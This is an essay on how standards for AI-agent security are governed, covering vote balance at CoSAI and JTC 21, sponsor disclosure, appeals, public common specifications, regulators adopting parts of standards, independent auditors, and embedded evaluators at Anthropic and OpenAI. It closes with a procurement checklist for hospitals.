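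Another option is to limit votes instead of seats. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the power grid, sorts its voters into ten segments, such as generators, large customers and small customers. Each segment has equal weight if at least ten of its members vote, and less if fewer do. Adding voters beyond ten therefore doesn't give a segment more weight, but the segments still need sensible boundaries.

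### The one-third rule at CoSAI and JTC 21

The ANSI rule does not bind CoSAI or JTC 21, but it is a useful measure of how far each is from balance. The table applies it to CoSAI's board and to Corporate Europe Observatory's partial list of people on JTC 21. The narrow count covers CoSAI's clear sellers and JTC 21's companies. The broad count adds consultancies and, for CoSAI, Thomson Reuters.

| | CoSAI | JTC 21 |
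|---|---|---|
| Members counted | 44 | 143 |
| Most that one category could hold | 14 | 47 |
| Industry, narrow count | 32 (73%) | 54 (38%) |
| Industry, broad count | 36 (82%) | 78 (55%) |
| Outsiders to add if nobody leaves, narrow count | 52 | 19 |
| Outsiders to add if nobody leaves, broad count | 64 | 91 |

CoSAI fails by a wide margin. To pass without recruiting new members, it could let only six of its 32 sellers keep their votes, even if all twelve of its other members stayed.

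It could come much closer to compliance on paper by dividing the sellers into smaller categories. Its five model developers and its nine cloud, chip and IT companies would each fit under the limit of 14, leaving only the 18 security vendors above it. Separating the vendors that test AI from those that sell monitoring might bring them under the limit too, without changing any votes. ANSI forbids standards developers to create categories to avoid the rule, but someone has to judge why a category exists. All 32 sellers belong in the same category when a clause would move a cost from vendors to hospitals.

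CoSAI would also have to change its voting threshold, because 14 sellers would still have enough votes to block any duty they disliked.

Whether JTC 21 would meet the limit depends on how ANSI would classify its members. Some of the 54 companies may mainly buy AI and so count as users, which might bring the producers under the limit. ANSI normally classifies a consultant by the employer or sponsor they represent, so 24 consultants with AI companies as clients would push the committee far over the limit. National bodies vote on finished standards, not the people on the list. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry, and the limit would be 17.

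### Finding out who pays

Applying a balance rule requires knowing whom the members represent. ANSI requires standards developers to tell any interested party, on request, each voting member's name, affiliation and interest category. For people who take part as individuals, developers must also name any sponsor that funds their participation. ANSI defended the sponsor rule by saying that even for an independent expert "someone is paying for their participation".

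Under such a rule, a newcomer to JTC 21 would have learned that seven people from seven countries shared a manager. The rule takes almost no effort to follow and excludes nobody. Its main gap is that it defines a sponsor as an organisation that pays specifically for the standards work. A consultant who earns most of her income from an AI vendor but pays her own travel costs may not have a sponsor to name in public, although the developer should learn of relevant funding when it classifies her. Publishing the names with the standard would help more than supplying them on request, because most readers will never ask for them.

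Disclosure should cover later jobs too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should carry out its AI law, discloses that one of its thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser has joined OpenAI. Readers can then look more carefully at the passages that affect those companies, though the moves don't make the advice wrong.

### Answered comments and appeals

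A public draft is of limited use if the committee can ignore the comments. Under ANSI's rules, standards developers must try to resolve each relevant objection and tell the objector in writing what they did and why. Committee members then see every unresolved objection and can change their votes. The committee must also announce any substantive change to the draft for public comment.

These rules would help the pharmacist who wants vendors to keep logs. Like CoSAI's board, an ANSI committee could still drop her clause, but it would have to invite comment on the change and give her a reason if she objected. The reason doesn't have to be good, and a busy committee may send the same sentence to dozens of people. A company that wants to delay a standard can also file hundreds of objections, each of which takes staff time.

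If the answer is inadequate, she can appeal. ANSI requires every developer to offer an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints. Any fee must be fixed and reasonable, and appellants must be able to request a waiver. Procedural complaints include claims that the committee did not give a technical issue a fair hearing. A hospital could therefore appeal on the grounds that the committee did not consider its evidence about malicious faxes, but usually not on the grounds that the committee considered the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. The hospital would also have to prove that the procedural failure harmed it.

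The first appeal goes to the organisation that made the decision. This arrangement is weak, as ASME showed when it investigated the Hydrolevel letter and cleared the officials involved, so a second appeal to ANSI is important. An affected party can also ask ANSI to withdraw a standard at any time, which could be valuable when attackers find a way around a recommended control.

### Free texts and paid seats

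In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overruled it, holding that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for refusal. A US appeals court had reached a related result in 2023, when it let Public.Resource.Org post standards that governments had made part of the law.

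Free access lets outside experts look for errors. But the European ruling didn't put every standard on a public website, and it came too late for anyone to influence a draft. The ruling also threatens the income of the bodies that sell standards. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission later in 2024 over the release of standards that incorporate theirs. Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, wants a "financially viable" solution to the access problem. Governments or the companies that take part will probably have to replace the lost income.

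Helping to write a standard is also much harder than reading one. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012) allows the EU to fund the four organisations it recognises as representing consumers and other outside groups. To qualify, the small-business organisation, for example, must be a non-profit with a mandate from similar groups in at least two-thirds of the member states. This funding directly addresses Olson's problem, because the public pays for work that no individual patient or clinic would find worthwhile.

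But the money goes to European organisations, while national bodies cast the votes. The European Disability Forum said at a March 2026 hearing that unequal participation was a particular problem at national level, according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. ECOS (2025), an environmental organisation, asked for stable funding and for mechanisms other than voting to offset civil society's small numbers.

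Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace Regulation 1025/2012. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business groups welcome the proposal's aims but ask for stronger representation. Their criticism is mildly reassuring, because groups that take public money might be expected to avoid criticising their funders.

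Consortia could also pay for seats. Farrell and Simcoe cited an estimate of $50,000 a year per representative, so ten representatives of hospitals and patients would cost $500,000 a year. CoSAI's nine premier sponsors pay a total of $630,000 a year. Paid seats would be a serious expense for CoSAI but a small one for Google or Microsoft. The sponsors shouldn't choose who fills these seats.

### When a public agency writes the text

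A government can avoid many of these problems by drafting the text itself. NIST publishes its drafts for free and takes comments from anyone, and its AES competition showed that this can work well. But companies can still afford to comment more often than hospitals can, and an agency that lacks expertise may depend on an adviser with its own interests, as NIST did on the NSA.

The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, after consulting an advisory forum and a committee of member states. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that doesn't match the request or adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect that no suitable harmonised standard will be available within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets the same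 presumption of conformity, and the Commission withdraws them once a harmonised standard replaces them.

Common specifications limit the damage a committee can do by stalling, because a vendor that prefers no standard gains less from delay if the Commission can write one itself. In its September 2025 letter, the European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would consider replacing deficient AI standards with common specifications.

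The Commission would still need engineers, and many of the best-qualified ones already sit on JTC 21. *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, also warns that the copyright question is unresolved and that adopting such specifications before the wider reform could fragment the system. The European Disability Forum goes much further, proposing that an accountable public body develop all harmonised standards.

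In its October proposal, the Commission also wants to make wider use of outside technical specifications "under defined conditions" and to let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times. That could save time where a consortium has already solved a problem. It could also give vendor-written guidance a shorter route into European law, so the conditions deserve as much attention as the deadlines.

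### Regulators that adopt part of a standard

Safety regulators often let industry write the standard and then reject parts of it. The NRC requires nuclear plants to follow much of ASME's boiler code, but its regulation specifies which editions apply and sets conditions on their use. The agency also publishes lists of which optional ASME rules, called code cases, it accepts, accepts with conditions or rejects.

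After workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor, the NRC ordered more inspections of reactor lids. In 2008 it replaced that order with an ASME code case. The industry's engineers supplied most of the text, but the NRC removed one of the code case's notes, changed some of the examination requirements and barred plants from using an appendix without its approval.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices. It can recognise all, part or none of a standard. For example, it recognised only part of the 2018 edition of ISO 10993-1, a standard for checking that device materials don't harm the body. A manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to the recognised part of a standard instead of submitting all the underlying evidence on that point. Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the agency must answer within 60 days and give reasons.

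Selective adoption works even when the committee was badly unbalanced, because the regulator judges the text. It also avoids the problem that later revisions cause under the Texas data-breach statute. When a US federal agency incorporates a published standard into its rules, it adopts a particular edition, and the committee's later changes have no legal force until the agency approves them.

Reviewing standards this way takes time and expertise. The NRC often adopts an ASME edition years after publication, and it needs staff who can spot a weak inspection interval in a long technical code. Its staff also sit on ASME committees, which helps them understand the code but may make them more sympathetic to it. AI agents change much faster than reactor vessels, so an agency that took three years to review guidance on prompt injection might approve advice that attackers had already defeated. It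 could still review the parts that change more slowly, such as rules on who must keep logs and how narrow an agent's permissions must be.

### Testers who did not write the standard

A sound standard does little good if vendors choose the people who check compliance with it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

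False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, according to results published in 2013, and the factories also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is still much better evidence than any comparison of certified and uncertified companies. A group of hospitals could copy the design by paying into a fund that picks the tester, so that a vendor with a poor result couldn't hire a more lenient tester the next year.

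American law took a more modest approach after Enron. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an audit firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and it has to replace the partner in charge every five years.

Incident reports provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's test. US airline pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Pilots might say much less if the reports went straight to the regulator or to an aircraft maker. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a new kind of failure but not how often it happens.

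Reporting duties for AI are incomplete. Makers of medical devices have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but an agent that drafts notes or sorts faxes may not count as a device. California's law aims mainly at catastrophic risks, so a single wrong dose would probably fall outside it. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Meanwhile, a hospital can require its vendor by contract to report failures at other customers.

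### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two of the companies that help steer CoSAI let outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto its publications.

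Anthropic could still redact parts of independent assessments, however. The first major test of this arrangement came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

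That right is valuable because it lets readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR about what was left out. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. Writing for the company, White (2026) explained in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material could help other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The chair replied the same day in Byrne (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from Parliament.

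His argument is strong if the committee can keep a secret. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn confidential, but unlike METR, they report it to an authority that can order the bank to change.

OpenAI named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published unusually full details of its own terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

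- Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
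- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

Refusing payment removes the assessors' most obvious reason to be lenient, but OpenAI still decides whether they return. Transluce itself rejects the label "employee-like" for its access. The board committee can read material that the public can't, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment, so a government agency would be a better second reader.

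Critics think assessors' access to OpenAI is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal chat system and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it at least has the right to explain such limits publicly.

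Independence also depends on social ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Few people understand advanced models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other, so applying the accountants' rules might leave nobody eligible. Rotating the assessors and having a second team repeat some of their work would be more practical.

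These assessments, like SAFA's planned tests, cover the laboratories and their models, not the agents that other vendors build with those models. A hospital can therefore use the arrangements mainly as an example for its own contracts.

### Whether careful process comes too late

The main objection to these safeguards is that they take time, and a standard protects nobody until it is published. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft is already late. If every objection to it needed a written answer and every answer could be appealed, attackers might have changed their methods before the standard appeared.

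The fixed waiting periods are shorter than the objection suggests. ANSI allows 30 days for comments on a new project and up to 60 on the draft, or about three months in all. If someone claims that the project duplicates an existing standard, discussions can add another three months. Substantive changes lead to further rounds of comment, and appeals can take longer still. In Simcoe's data, the average IETF standard took more than two years, even though the IETF had no balance rule.

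Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends largely on how long the text stays useful. Suppose a quick guide prevents ten incidents a month, while a better one takes six months longer but prevents twelve. The better guide matches the quick one's total three years after the quick one came out. Five years after that release, the better guide has prevented 648 incidents and the quick one 600. But if new attacks make both obsolete after a year, the quick guide prevents 120 and the better one only 72.

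This suggests treating different parts of a standard differently. A list of current attacks soon goes out of date, so a consortium should publish it fast and revise it often. The division of duties between vendors and hospitals should go through the full process, because it stays current for longer and sellers have the least reason to correct each other on it. ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* makes a similar point from the consumer side, accepting quicker documents only as a last resort and with everyone still involved.

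A standard written quickly can also stay advisory until it has been reviewed more fully, because haste does the most harm when a law or contract makes the standard binding. Several safeguards take almost no time. A committee can disclose its members' employers on the day it first meets, and making the standard free to download doesn't delay its release.

Americans seem willing to accept some delay. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The question didn't specify how long the delay would be, or what patients might lose before a useful tool is approved.

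### Before relying on a consortium's text

A hospital or grid operator can adopt the parts of a standard it trusts and add its own conditions, as the NRC and FDA do on a larger scale. Deciding what to adopt and what to add should take a few people a few days.

1. Who wrote and approved the text, and who paid them? If sellers held more than a third of the votes, check every duty that falls on the buyer.
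2. Could the vendor perform any of those duties more cheaply or reliably? If so, move them to the vendor in the contract.
3. Which dangers does the text leave out? A guide to attacks may not cover an agent that invents a drug dose or misreads a sensor without any attacker.
4. Which requirements could a product fail? Where there are none, set your own, such as the narrowest permissions the agent can work with and the share of test attacks it must withstand.
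5. Who tested the product, who chose the tester, and what couldn't the tester see or publish?
6. Will the vendor tell you about serious failures at other customers, and how soon?
7. Does the contract name a dated edition? Don't accept later versions automatically.
8. Can staff stop the agent and carry on by hand? Try it on a night shift in the hospital, or in a control-room exercise with the agent disconnected from the grid.
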